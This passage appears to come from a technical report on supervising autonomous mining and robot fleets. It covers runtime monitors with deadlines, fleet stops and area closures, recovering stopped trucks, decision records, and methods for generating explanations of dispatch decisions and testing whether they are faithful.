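- Component: the permission link
- Timing: within 2 seconds
- Response: a receipt with the same number has arrived

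FRET translates the fields into temporal logic. It can write the formula to refer only to past events, so a monitor can evaluate it at any moment. A second tool, Ogma, translates the formula into a monitoring language called Copilot, whose compiler generates C code. According to *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020), the code needs a predictable amount of memory and time, so it suits the small computers on board vehicles.

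*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains that FRET interprets a requirement with an empty timing field as "eventually". Without a deadline, this monitor could never detect a violation, because the receipt might still arrive after the log ends. The deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, which a monitor can check.

Here are two logs from Truck 12, one that passes and one that fails.

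| Log | Truck's clock | Event | Monitor's timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 14:02:10.0 | Grant 881 for the ramp arrives | Starts |
| | 14:02:10.1 | Truck sends acknowledgement 881 | 0.1 s |
| | 14:02:10.5 | Receipt 881 arrives | Stops at 0.5 s |
| Failing | 14:31:07.0 | Grant 902 for the ramp arrives | Starts |
| | 14:31:07.1 | Truck sends acknowledgement 902 | 0.1 s |
| | 14:31:08.2 | A second copy of receipt 881 arrives | Keeps running, because the number is wrong |
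| | 14:31:09.0 | Nothing more has arrived | 2.0 s: violation, and the truck brakes |

A monitor that ignored the numbers would have accepted the old receipt. All the times come from the truck's own clock, so it doesn't matter if the server's clock differs.

At 40 kilometres an hour, the truck travels 22 metres in the two seconds and needs another 52 metres to stop on a wet road. The server should therefore send the grant while the truck is at least 75 metres from the ramp. Otherwise, the truck could stop with its front on the ramp.

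### Where the monitor has to run

The monitor that stops the truck has to run on the truck. A monitor on the server could detect the missing acknowledgement, but it would have to send the stop order over the link that had just failed.

The server still needs its own monitor to keep the ramp closed. If no acknowledgement arrives, either the grant or the acknowledgement got lost, and the server can't determine which, so Truck 12 may be holding a valid grant. If only the receipt gets lost, Truck 12 stops unnecessarily while the server keeps the ramp reserved for it, which wastes time but endangers nobody.

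The monitors that Perez and colleagues generated run only when new data arrives, so if the permission link is their only input and it goes silent, they would never check whether two seconds have passed. They also send a message only when they detect a violation, so a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found no violation. Perez and colleagues mention checking at fixed times as a possible extension. The mine would need this, with the truck's clock triggering a check perhaps ten times a second. The monitor should also send a steady signal to the brake system, which would apply the brakes if the signal stopped.

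The tools only detect and report violations, so the mine's engineers have to write the code that brakes the trucks. A mistake in that code or in the rule could stop healthy trucks. If there are 2,000 permissions a day and one receipt in 1,000 takes longer than two seconds, the fleet will make two needless stops a day. The engineers should measure the network's delays before they choose the deadline. They can also prove the monitor correct, since it is far smaller than the software it checks. *Safe-ROS* (2025) takes this approach, using a formally verified safety function to supervise a robot's main software.

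### Withdrawing an order

A central monitor can also block orders, but blocking a message doesn't always stop the work. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) addresses this problem in ROS 2, the robot messaging software. In ROS 2, a long task such as driving to a place begins with a request that the robot accepts or rejects. To block the request before the robot accepts it, the monitor has to return a proper rejection, or the program that made the request will keep waiting. Once the robot has accepted, the monitor has to send a cancellation with the task's identification number, because blocking progress reports only hides the work from whoever ordered it.

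In one of their simulations, a robot carried a box while separate programs controlled its wheels and gripper. Neither program took account of the other. Two metres into a five-metre drive, a request to open the gripper arrived. Without the monitor, the robot dropped the box, but with the monitor running, the gripper stayed closed and the robot kept driving.

The monitor added about 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, depending on how much data the task produced. That is small compared with a two-second deadline, but a batch of 400 very short tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The test ran one task at a time and used a checker that approved everything. At the mine, 40 trucks might reconnect together after a network failure. If their checks ran one after another at 17 milliseconds each, the last truck would wait about 0.7 seconds, a third of its deadline.

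### Monitoring the assumptions

Monitors can also check the assumptions about braking and positions on which the proof of the permission rules depends.

Road friction is the more urgent concern. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reports that lost traction on wet roads accounted for 27% of driverless-truck incidents in a four-year study of the Jimblebar mine. Drivers could see the rain and warn one another, whereas the driverless trucks relied on traction control and on people setting speed limits. The same study found that the overall incident rate fell by more than 90% as the mine introduced driverless trucks, so the wet-road incidents were a large share of a much smaller total.

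The imaginary mine's 52-metre stopping distance assumes that the brakes can slow a truck by 1.5 metres per second every second. If a truck's wheels slip and it slows by only 1.0, it needs 73 metres to stop. The monitor should lower the limit on that road from 40 to 33 kilometres an hour to bring the stopping distance back to 52 metres. Gentle braking without slip shows only that the road has enough grip for gentle braking, so the mine needs occasional firmer test stops on a safe stretch when rain begins.

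The fixed markers that reveal a base-station error can also show which trucks to stop. Suppose the proof allows a position error of up to half a metre. If Truck 12 alone is 3 metres off at a marker, its own equipment is probably faulty and it should stop. If the next four trucks are also 3 metres off in the same direction, the base station is the likely cause, and the whole fleet should stop. Someone may instead have moved the marker, which a second marker would reveal.

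A monitor that reacted to every odd reading would raise many false alarms. It can avoid some of them by reacting only when a condition lasts. In Perez and colleagues' example, the requirement applies only after a drone's motor current has stayed high for ten seconds in strong wind, and the current then has ten seconds to fall. Ten seconds is too long to wait for a warning about a loaded truck's brakes, because the truck would travel 111 metres in that time at 40 kilometres an hour.

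### Slow, stop, close or halt everything

Once a monitor reports a fault, the supervisory system has four main responses.

| Response | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A reduced margin, such as a wet road | Does little if a truck's position is wrong |
| Stop one machine | A fault in that machine | Blocks the road until someone recovers it |
| Close an area | A danger in a known place, such as a rockfall or a person on foot | The boundary may be too small, and trucks queue outside it |
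| Stop the fleet | A shared or unknown cause, such as a bad map | Leaves trucks standing everywhere, including on the ramp |

The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and suggests restricted operating modes after minor events. Mines in Western Australia have had to stop whole fleets. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a lightning strike in January 2018 that made a driverless truck's tyre explode. The site stopped every autonomous truck, evacuated the area and closed everything within 400 metres. That October, an autonomous drill rig hit a parked vehicle, and staff deactivated the rest of the fleet while they tested the hazard detection. This was sensible because the other machines might have had the same fault.

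When the cause is unclear, the mine should choose the wider response and narrow it as information comes in. A position error on one truck might justify stopping that truck alone, but only after the other trucks have passed a marker without trouble.

The order also has to specify how hard to brake. In a 2016 incident, a truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, corrected its path and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. When it crossed the lane edge again, a stop event made it brake heavily, and it slid another 20 metres, stopping 4 metres outside the lane. At Jimblebar, network failures stopped trucks immediately and often sent them out of their lanes. A truck that loses its link still holds its section and can stop gently within it, so it usually has no reason to brake that hard, and the mine should reserve full braking for an obstacle ahead.

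### A safe state for each kind of machine

Road-vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the position a failing car ends up in. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this condition is only the least risky one available at the time and isn't necessarily safe. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* recommends weighing both the risk of the manoeuvre and the risk of the place where the vehicle stops. For a truck with a weak brake on the ramp, stopping at once keeps the manoeuvre short but blocks the only road to Shovel 4, while driving on to the lay-by clears the road but relies on the weak brake for longer.

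A flying drone falls if its motors stop, so it can only pause by hovering, which requires power and a reliable position. If it has six minutes of battery left and needs two to land, it can hover for at most four. The site therefore has to have a landing place clear before anyone orders the drones to hold. A drone that has lost its satellite position may drift while hovering, so landing immediately is often better.

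An underwater vehicle usually has the opposite problem, since it can hardly communicate until it surfaces. If it is slightly lighter than water, it will rise even without power, and at the surface it can use radio and satellite positioning. But a ship may hit it there, and it can't surface beneath a hull or a platform. Its orders should therefore specify areas where it must move sideways before surfacing or stay down. In a mixed fleet, the supervisory system can't assume that sending the same stop command to every machine will make them equally safe.

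### When the stopped truck is the hazard

In October 2018, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp in Western Australia, and the mine created a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker who came to recover the truck drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided. The recovered truck hadn't yet begun to broadcast its position, and its driver had no way to know this. Haight and Burgess-Limerick observe that every component worked as intended. To prevent such a collision, the imaginary mine should close the whole road before anyone moves a stopped truck, and reopen it only after the server has received the truck's position.

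A lost link can also be dangerous when it returns. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its communications failed, then reversed into a parked truck after they returned. *Not so autonomous* attributes the collision to a wifi outage in its headline, while the company's chief executive denied that the autonomous haulage system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some error involving the wifi link between the truck and the control room. It isn't publicly known why the truck moved again after its sensors detected the parked one.

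For cars, Kröger and Brettin cite a standard, ISO 23793-1:2024, under which resuming from a minimal risk condition always requires human interaction. They note that neither the standards nor the regulations explain in detail how to resume. They list nearly 30 reasons for stopping. Resuming is hard because the operator must work out which reason applied and whether it still does, often from incomplete data. At the imaginary mine, a truck that is only waiting for a permission can drive off without human approval, so people on the ground must be able to tell it from one that has stopped because of a fault.

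In the near miss where the two trucks drove off as operators came to board them, the operators hadn't looked at the lights that showed each truck's mode. DMIRS responded by asking mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. A single light that comes on only when the truck can't move would be easier to use than several colours for several modes.

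### Dead zones

Closing an area has had less formal study than stopping a fleet. *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, an October 2026 study from TU Dortmund, examines area closure for warehouse vehicles. European standards already require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck, so the researchers propose adding area closure for local faults.

The model is a grid of square cells. Each robot follows a collision-free timetable that a planner has already made, moving one cell or waiting at each time step. A dead zone consists of a rectangle of cells and the time when the system announces it, with no end time. A robot inside the zone must stay there because it may be out of control. Robots whose remaining routes miss the zone carry on as before.

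In basic handling, a robot whose route crosses the zone drives into it and stops there permanently. The researchers call this trivially safe, but their safety property covers only robots outside the zone, so two robots heading for the same one-cell zone could collide in it without violating the property. The strategy also conflicts with the study's aim of keeping operating robots out of dead zones. Entering the zone might be acceptable when it contains a spilled box, but at the mine it could contain a mechanic, so trucks would have to stop before its edge.

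The second strategy lets robots escape by driving around the zone. The ring is all the cells that touch the zone, including at the corners. Let P be the number of cells in the ring, which is 8 for a one-cell zone and 16 for a zone of three by three. A robot follows its old route to the ring, drives counterclockwise around it without waiting, and rejoins the old route on the other side. It then follows its old timetable, shifted by the time it lost or gained. If the robot is too close to turn away, or the shift would exceed P steps, it uses basic handling and drives into the zone.

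### Why robots must stay 2P + 1 cells apart

The detour could bring a robot into the path of another that is still on time. The researchers rule this out by limiting how far any robot can be from its planned position.

Suppose a robot has driven m steps around the ring. It could return to its entry cell by driving the other P − m steps, so it is at most P − m cells from that cell. On its planned route, it would have gone at most m cells from the entry cell in the same time. It is therefore at most (P − m) + m = P cells from its planned position. After it leaves the ring, it is at most P steps early or late, so it is still at most P cells from its planned position.

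Now take two robots whose planned positions are always at least 2P + 1 cells apart. In the worst case, each moves P cells towards the other, which leaves

(2P + 1) − P − P = 1 cell.

Two robots can't be in the same cell. Even if the first runs P steps late and the second P steps early, the first has moved on before the second arrives. Neighbouring robots could still collide by swapping places, so the proof rules that out separately. The required spacing is 17 cells for a one-cell zone and 33 for a three-by-three zone.

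### What the simulations found

The researchers tested the strategies on a 50 by 50 grid, with 1,000 time steps per run and 30 random seeds for each configuration. A dead zone appeared at a random step between 166 and 333. They also tried the escape strategy with two smaller spacings that the proof doesn't cover. With 15 robots, the fleet finished approximately these numbers of jobs.

| Strategy | Spacing in cells (one-cell zone / three by three) | Jobs, one-cell zone | Jobs, three by three |
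|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | No extra spacing | 50 | 50 |
| Basic handling | No extra spacing | 210 | 210 |
| Escape, spacing 2P + 1 | 17 / 33 | 74 | 38 |
| Escape, spacing P + 1 | 9 / 17 | 120 | 75 |
| Escape, spacing P/2 | 4 / 8 | 160 | 125 |

Basic handling finished by far the most jobs but lost one or two robots per event. Guaranteed escape lost at most the robot already in the zone. But because a zone could appear at any time, the robots had to keep their distance right from the start of the run. Only about 5 of the 15 could be on the floor at once, or about 2.5 with the larger zone. With that zone, guaranteed escape finished fewer jobs than switching off the whole fleet a quarter of the way through the run.

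There were no collisions at the two larger spacings. At the smallest, with 25 robots and a one-cell zone, one run in 30 (3%) had a collision, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Similarly, 30 clean runs at a spacing of P + 1 can't rule out a collision in one run out of ten. The researchers suggest this spacing as a possible middle ground and acknowledge that nobody has proved it safe.

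### A full stop that never ends

The comparison is biased against a full stop because the simulated fleet never restarts. It finished about 50 jobs and lost about 175, so an undisturbed fleet would have finished about 225, or 0.225 per time step. If the fleet could restart and immediately work at its old rate, a stop of about 67 steps would lose the same 15 jobs as basic handling, without sacrificing any robots outside the zone.

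Guaranteed escape does much worse in this comparison. With a one-cell zone, the fleet finished 74 jobs, a third of the undisturbed total. The method would beat ordinary emergency stops only if those stops kept the fleet idle more than two-thirds of the time. The researchers are considering remote sites where robots are irreplaceable and a complete stop may be impossible. For an ordinary warehouse or mine, their figures are a strong argument against this kind of spacing.

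The proof also depends on simplifications that don't hold for haul trucks. It assumes that all robots move at the same speed and can turn away at once, so a robot one cell from the zone can still avoid it. With 15-metre cells and a two-second delay in the order, a truck at 40 kilometres an hour on a wet road would need about five cells to stop, and any truck closer than that would end up in the zone. Loaded trucks also climb more slowly than empty ones descend, so trucks travel different distances during the same delay.

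The guarantee covers one zone at a time. A second zone is safe if every robot affected by the first has finished its trip, but two faults in quick succession could push a robot more than P cells from its planned position. The ring must also be fully drivable, which rules out the mine's single-lane ramp. The model does not include people or manned vehicles.

The mine can avoid the spacing problem because its trucks don't follow a fixed timetable. The supervisory system closes an area by no longer granting permissions for the sections inside it. Trucks already there stop, and trucks outside continue or take another road. A rerouted truck that arrives late waits for its next permission, so it doesn't need a 17-cell gap to avoid a collision.

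Closing a section of road can still cause a deadlock. If the ramp closes while three trucks are at Shovel 4, they have no way out, and trucks waiting at the top may fill the lay-by and block the road to the crusher. Engineers should run the model checker again with each important section closed and decide in advance where trucks will queue. For the ramp, dispatch has to send trucks elsewhere as soon as the closure begins, before the lay-by fills.

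## Designing explanations for operators, engineers and investigators

When the supervisory system closes the ramp to Shovel 4, trucks start going to other shovels, and the human supervisor may wonder why. The grader's driver, an engineer or an accident investigator may later ask about the same decision. Each needs a different answer, so the mine should work out who will ask and what they will want to know before it builds software to explain the system's decisions.

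### Who asks, and how soon

| Person | Typical question | Time available | Useful answer | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supervisor | What is wrong, and what should I do? | Seconds | One cause, the machines affected and the possible actions | Current faults, permissions and stops |
| Worker on site | Where will that truck go? | At least 10 seconds before the truck turns | The road the truck may use and its next turn | Permissions, routes and the map version |
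| Engineer | Why does this keep happening? | Hours or days | A pattern across many decisions, and the rule or input behind it | Months of decisions with their inputs and results |
| Investigator | What data did the system have, and what did it order? | Weeks | A timeline of what the system received, what it ordered and what the machines did | A protected copy of every message, software version and human action |

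People read about four words a second, so a message for a five-second glance has room for about 20 words. Suppose a communications trailer fails and two trucks stop. The screen could show "Trailer 3 is down. Trucks 12 and 30 have stopped. All other trucks are connected", with a button to send a technician. In the near miss that DMIRS investigated, staff overestimated how many vehicles had lost contact, and a message like this could have corrected them.

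Workers on site need to know where a truck will go before it moves. In the collision that WorkSafe WA describes, the water cart's driver did not learn the truck's path in time. A driver travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 33 metres in the 3 seconds it might take to notice and understand a warning. If the vehicle brakes like the mine's trucks on a wet road, it needs another 41 metres to stop, about 10 seconds after the warning. The vehicle's display should also distinguish the road the truck is permitted to use from the rest of its route, which dispatch may still change. Someone on foot has no display, so the truck itself needs an indicator.

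An engineer can wait a day for an answer but needs to see many decisions together. If Truck 12 stops at the ramp 30 times in a month, knowing that 26 of those stops followed a late message from the same radio mast is more useful than knowing the cause of one stop.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard that also separates audiences: users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For each audience, an assessor rates a system from 0 to 5 by checking it against the properties required at each level. The draft defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the recipient. For bystanders, the first requirement is that a machine make clear it is autonomous. Knowing that the truck was autonomous would not have helped the water cart's driver, so a mine should add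 its own requirement that trucks show where they are going.

### What to record

Software usually discards the data behind a decision unless it is designed to keep that data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard for a robot's equivalent of an aircraft flight recorder, which stores sensor data, movements and control decisions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds high-level decisions and, for robots that take spoken commands, the raw audio and the speech recogniser's transcript. At the imaginary mine, the recorder would store what the supervisor typed alongside the commands the language model proposed, so that an investigator could find where the model misread the supervisor.

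A fleet needs more than 40 separate recorders. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* recommends recording the activity of each robot, the arrangement of the whole group and every intervention by the operating team. For each dispatch decision, the mine could keep:

- the positions, queues and road closures that the software used, with the age of each report
- the versions of the map, the rules and the learned model
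- every shovel it considered, with its score or the rule that excluded it
- the order, the truck's acknowledgement and any change a person made
- the explanation that appeared on the screen

In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, fire and rescue staff wanted robot swarms to store all their data with timestamps. Dispatch decisions take up little space, since 2,000 a day at 50 kilobytes each add up to about 37 gigabytes a year. Raw sensor data takes up much more. If each truck produces 10 megabytes a second, 40 trucks produce about 35 terabytes a day. The trucks could overwrite most of it and save only the minutes around a hard stop, a fault or a near miss.

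The server should write each record to a separate computer before it sends the order. Otherwise, a crash could destroy the evidence about the order that caused it. The record also has to preserve false data. If a surveyor corrects the map and deletes the old version, nobody can reproduce the decisions based on the old map.

### Tracing a decision through the rules

When hand-written rules make a decision, software can explain it by working backwards through the record. Suppose Truck 12 is standing at the top of the ramp:

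1. Truck 12 is waiting because the server refused its request for the ramp.
2. The server refused because only one truck may hold the ramp.
3. Its record listed Truck 30 as the holder.
4. It had not released Truck 30's permission because that truck's last position report placed its rear on the ramp.

A trace ends when it reaches a sensor report, a stored setting or a human action. The supervisor usually needs to know only that Truck 30 holds the ramp. An engineer would also want to know how old the truck's position report is. If it is ten minutes old, the truck's radio may have failed and the truck may have already left the ramp.

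This trace is faithful if it lists the rules that actually ran. It works less well for an optimiser, which may compare thousands of plans before choosing one. A complete list of those comparisons would be accurate but too long for anyone to use.

### Solving again with the alternative imposed

People usually want to know why a plan contains one choice instead of another, rather than see a complete list of reasons. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed plans from three scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total asked for this kind of comparison. People often left the alternative unstated. "Why is Truck 12 going to Shovel 2?" could mean "instead of Shovel 4" or "instead of Truck 15", so the software should show which alternative it has assumed.

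Suppose Truck 12 is 8 minutes from Shovel 2, which has no queue, and 4 minutes from Shovel 4, where the software predicts a 9-minute wait on arrival. It sends the truck to Shovel 2. Krarup and colleagues' method would explain this choice in four steps:

1. The supervisor asks, "Why Shovel 2 instead of Shovel 4?"
2. The software turns the question into a constraint. In the notation of the dispatch problem, x(12, 4) = 1.
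3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the original problem.
4. The solver finds the best plan that meets the constraint, and the software compares this plan with the original.

At Shovel 4, Truck 12 would start loading after 4 + 9 = 13 minutes instead of 8. But the solver may also move other trucks. If Truck 15 needed 10 minutes to start loading at Shovel 1, it could take Truck 12's place at Shovel 2 and start after 8. Truck 12 would lose 5 minutes and Truck 15 would gain 2, so the fleet would lose 3 in total. A good answer would be, "Truck 12 can start loading 5 minutes sooner at Shovel 2. Sending it to Shovel 4 would delay the fleet by 3 minutes in total."

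This answer depends on what the 9 minutes measures. If it is the current queue time and no other truck joins, 4 of those minutes will pass while Truck 12 drives there. The truck would then wait 5 minutes and start loading 9 minutes from now, so Shovel 2 would save it only 1 minute.

An explanation of a dispatching decision has to use the data recorded when the software made the decision, because the queue at a shovel may have cleared by the time someone asks. It should also use the same solver. If a bug made the dispatching software ignore queues and pick Shovel 2 by chance, a different solver could still produce a sensible reason for the choice. Krarup and colleagues note that their explanations cannot directly address questions about how the planner works.

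The alternative is sometimes better, because the solver can run out of time before it finds the best plan. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) explains vehicle routes for a passenger service and lets users ask whether examining another option further would change the recommendation. A dispatcher that finds a better plan this way should offer it to the supervisor instead of justifying the old one.

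An explanation can also expose bad data if it includes the values the software used. Schneider, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CE-MRS*, planted errors in the descriptions of simulated rescue robots and their tasks. One explanation showed an ambulance travelling at 40 metres a second, when the correct speed was 8. People given such explanations fixed 63% of the errors, compared with 30% using another method, though they were no better at judging whether a whole plan was correct. At the mine, the answer about Truck 12 should therefore include the predicted wait and the age of the queue report.

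### When the true cause was a closed ramp

Now suppose the grader was on the ramp when dispatch sent Truck 12 to Shovel 2. The travel times and the queue are the same, but the correct answer is "The ramp to Shovel 4 is closed because the grader is on it."

An explanation about the queue would still look right, since Shovel 4 did have a 9-minute queue. But the supervisor might wait for the queue to clear without realising that loaded trucks could not leave the shovel.

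Solving again gives no plan this time because no route to Shovel 4 satisfies the rules, so the software has to find out which rules are responsible. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) criticises an earlier method for reporting only the first point at which an alternative fails. If Truck 12 also had too little fuel to climb back up, the answer should list both obstacles, because a supervisor who knew only about the grader might move it off the ramp for nothing.

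### Changing the cited factor

A tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it cites and running the decision again. The dispatcher in this example would make these choices:

| Ramp | Wait at Shovel 4 | Shovel for Truck 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 minutes | Shovel 2 |
| Open | None | Shovel 4 |
| Closed | 9 minutes | Shovel 2 |
| Closed | None | Shovel 2 |

Removing the queue changes the choice only if the ramp was open, so the explanation about the queue passes in that case and fails if the ramp was closed.

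However, reopening the ramp alone also changes nothing, because the queue would still make Shovel 4 slower. A tester who changed only one factor at a time would reject both the true explanation and the false one. Changing both factors together shows that either obstacle was enough to rule out Shovel 4. The trace shows that the closed ramp was the actual reason, because the dispatcher excluded Shovel 4 before it compared any times. The most useful answer includes both facts: "The ramp is closed. Even if it were open, Truck 12 would load 5 minutes sooner at Shovel 2."

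The mine can run this test automatically on recorded decisions, using a copy of the dispatcher that cannot send orders. Testing 300 explanations without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 are unfaithful, by the same calculation as for the brake tests. The sample has to include closures and storms, because always giving the queue as the reason would pass the test on most ordinary days. Testers should also vary factors that the explanation omits. If a small change in one of them changes the decision, the explanation has probably left out something important.

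### Why a fluent answer may be wrong

A language model can turn a record into readable sentences, but they may not describe the real cause, because the model produces text that fits its input and training. If the input lists distances and queues but not road closures, the likely explanation is that Truck 12 went to Shovel 2 to avoid a queue. With the ramp closed, this explanation fails the test. Adding the closure to the input makes a correct explanation more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the queue is still in the input and is still a plausible reason.

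The same problem can arise when the language model made the decision itself. Suppose it proposes closing the ramp and gives the grader as its reason. The explanation is also generated text, and it may not match the computation that produced the proposal. To test the explanation, an engineer can run the model many times with the grader in the input and many times without it, since the output can vary between runs. If the model proposes closing the ramp in 19 of 20 runs with the grader and 18 of 20 without it, the grader probably had little effect on the proposal.

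A safer design would limit the language model to translating the supervisor's question into a constraint, which the supervisor could check on the screen. The system would then fill fixed sentence templates with the answer from the record. Schneider and colleagues also build their explanations from templates. The sentences are repetitive, but an engineer can check them all in advance.

### Scoring the inputs of a learned model

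The mine's optimiser relies on a learned model to predict travel times, and no list of rules explains those predictions. A common approach scores each input by its contribution to the prediction. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes.

The tiny network from the discussion of learned models shows how this works. It predicts 5 minutes with no queue on a dry road, 9 with two trucks waiting on a dry road, 5 with no queue on a wet road, and 4 with two trucks waiting on a wet road. To explain the prediction of 4 minutes, the method starts from the 5 minutes for a dry road and no queue:

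- Adding the queue first raises the prediction by 4 minutes. Adding it after the rain lowers the prediction by 1. The queue's score is (4 − 1)/2 = +1.5 minutes.
- Adding the rain first changes nothing. Adding it after the queue lowers the prediction by 5 minutes. The rain's score is (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5 minutes.

The scores add up to −1, the difference between 5 and 4 minutes. The rain's score is helpful, because an engineer would see at once that rain should not shorten a trip. But the queue's score is misleading, because it suggests that the queue lengthened the predicted trip. On the wet road, removing the queue would raise the prediction from 4 to 5 minutes.

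*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) objects that, in general, such scores are not guaranteed to describe the model's workings correctly or to agree with the physics of the machine. They can help an engineer look for faults, but a supervisor who acted on the queue's score could easily do the wrong thing.

### Splitting a plan into stages

Some explanations have to cover the whole fleet. In a warehouse, a person may have to approve a plan for 30 robots whose paths cross many times on the map, though the robots reach each crossing at different times. *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022) shows how to split such a plan into a series of pictures, each with no crossing paths.

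The program extends the first stage one time step at a time until a robot enters a place that another robot has already used in that stage. It then starts a new stage at that step. If Robot A uses a junction at step 2 and Robot B uses it at step 4, the picture of the first stage covers steps 1 to 3, and the picture of the second starts at step 4.

An ordinary planner may produce too many stages for anyone to check, so Kottinger and colleagues changed the planner to look for paths that need fewer. On a grid of 33 by 33 cells with 30 robots, one version reduced the number of stages from about 24 to 6, but the robots had to travel further. At five seconds for each stage's picture, checking the plan would take half a minute instead of two minutes.

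Each stage ends one time step before the next begins, so the pictures omit the move between stages. Two robots that swapped places during that move would collide without their paths crossing in either picture. The planner rules out such swaps, but a person who relied on the pictures to catch a faulty planner could miss one. Starting each picture from the last positions in the previous one would include the missing move. The pictures are also accurate only if every robot keeps to the timetable, so they would be of little use for haul trucks, which wait for permissions.

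### Summarising what learned machines do

Machines that learn to cooperate may have no plan to show in a diagram. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) summarise the behaviour of teams in which each robot follows its own learned policy and sees only its surroundings. Such teams are more like a group of underwater vehicles than the mine's centrally dispatched trucks.

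Boggess and colleagues' program takes a list of each robot's tasks, in the order the robot completed them, and merges the lists into one diagram. If one robot clears a hatch and another scans a pipe before they lift the pipe together, the diagram has arrows from clearing and scanning to lifting. It has no arrow between clearing and scanning because the lists don't show which came first. Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram preserves every robot's order of tasks.

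To answer a question such as "When do they lift the pipe?", the program compares diagrams from many runs and finds the shortest set of conditions that separates cases in which the robots lift the pipe from cases in which they don't. It uses "must" for conditions it can establish and "may" for tasks whose order is unclear. In small tests, students and others from university mailing lists answered more questions correctly with these summaries and explanations than with a simpler method.

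The method is much less useful when the robots' work is loosely coordinated. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it found no certain conditions and 153 possible ones. In a rescue simulation with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so the "most frequent" diagram would represent only one run. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other ways to summarise a policy, including sample sequences of behaviour and the critical states in which a choice matters most. For the mine's dispatcher, an engineer could start with the decisions in which choosing the second-best shovel would have lost the most ore.

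An investigator should be careful with all of these summaries. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the answers from an earlier version of the method describe likely paths, not a particular run. A diagram that Boggess and colleagues' program makes from one mission's records can help establish what happened on that mission, but an answer based on simulated runs cannot.

### The Central Executive

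All of these methods can be added to a finished system, but they may lack data that the system never kept. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose building the explanations into the system from the start in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. Their design has a Central Executive made up of two programs. The first is a decision-making agent that uses its goals and beliefs to choose among plans people have written in advance. Its beliefs are logical statements derived from sensor data. The second is an Explainer that stores the sensor data, the beliefs and the event that triggered each plan. Other components may exchange messages directly only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. The design confines learned models to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects.

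In one example, an imaginary rover inspects drums of nuclear waste. An operator asks why it went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B. The Explainer finds that a sensor reading led to the belief that an obstacle blocked the way to B, and that this belief triggered the plan to go to C. It could add a camera image so the operator can check whether the obstacle is real.

An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go somewhere. The agent evaluates the instruction without carrying it out, and the Explainer reports, for example, that the destination is too close to a drum. At the mine, an inspector could use such a dry run to ask why Truck 12 can't enter the ramp behind Truck 30. The answer covers only that situation, unlike a model checker's result. Luckcuck and colleagues chose this kind of agent partly because a model checker can examine the program the agent actually runs.

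Nobody had yet built the architecture or tested its explanations on users. Applying it to a fleet would also raise a problem that a single rover doesn't have, because a truck that brakes for an obstacle while its radio is down can't report its reason to the central Explainer at the time. The truck has to store the reason and send it later, and until then the Explainer should show the cause as unknown.

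### The timed-automata supervisor

*Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for Robust Multi-Agent Robotic Systems* (Pirayeshshirazinezhad and Fathi, 2025) uses a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, to supervise two spacecraft that together form a telescope. Its seven states include a transient phase, in which the spacecraft turn into position, and a science phase, in which they observe. Written rules determine when to switch states. For example, the spacecraft enter the science phase after a set time in the transient phase. A neural network supplies that time and the controller's settings, and predicts the resulting energy use and pointing error.

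An operator can see which rule caused a switch and what the network predicts the settings will achieve. But a readable rule can depend on a number that nobody can explain. The transient phase was supposed to last between 7.2 and 72 seconds, yet the 99th percentile of the network's predictions was 129 seconds, an error that a simple range check would catch. A trace would correctly show that the spacecraft switched when the time was up, but not why the network predicted such a long time.

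Written rules make some mistakes easier to find. The printed condition for moving on to the next target is true while observing time remains, so its inequality appears to be reversed. A reader can question that condition, but could not find a similar mistake by reading a neural network's parameters.

Pirayeshshirazinezhad and Fathi demonstrated the complete design only in a simulation of the spacecraft. They also ran a simulated underwater test, but without the supervisor or the neural network. It showed that the underlying controller could keep two vehicles in formation despite currents, but it provides no evidence about explanations. They state that the design reduces operators' workload but report no test with operators.

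### Does readability cost performance?

If people can read how a dispatcher makes its decisions, the mine doesn't need a second program to estimate the reasons for them. The usual objection is that readable models perform worse. The industry white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) notes that linear models are easy to interpret but do poorly on complex problems, while neural networks cope well with data that have many dimensions. There is some support for this objection in dispatch, where Meng and colleagues' learned dispatcher beat the best hand-written rule by 23%.

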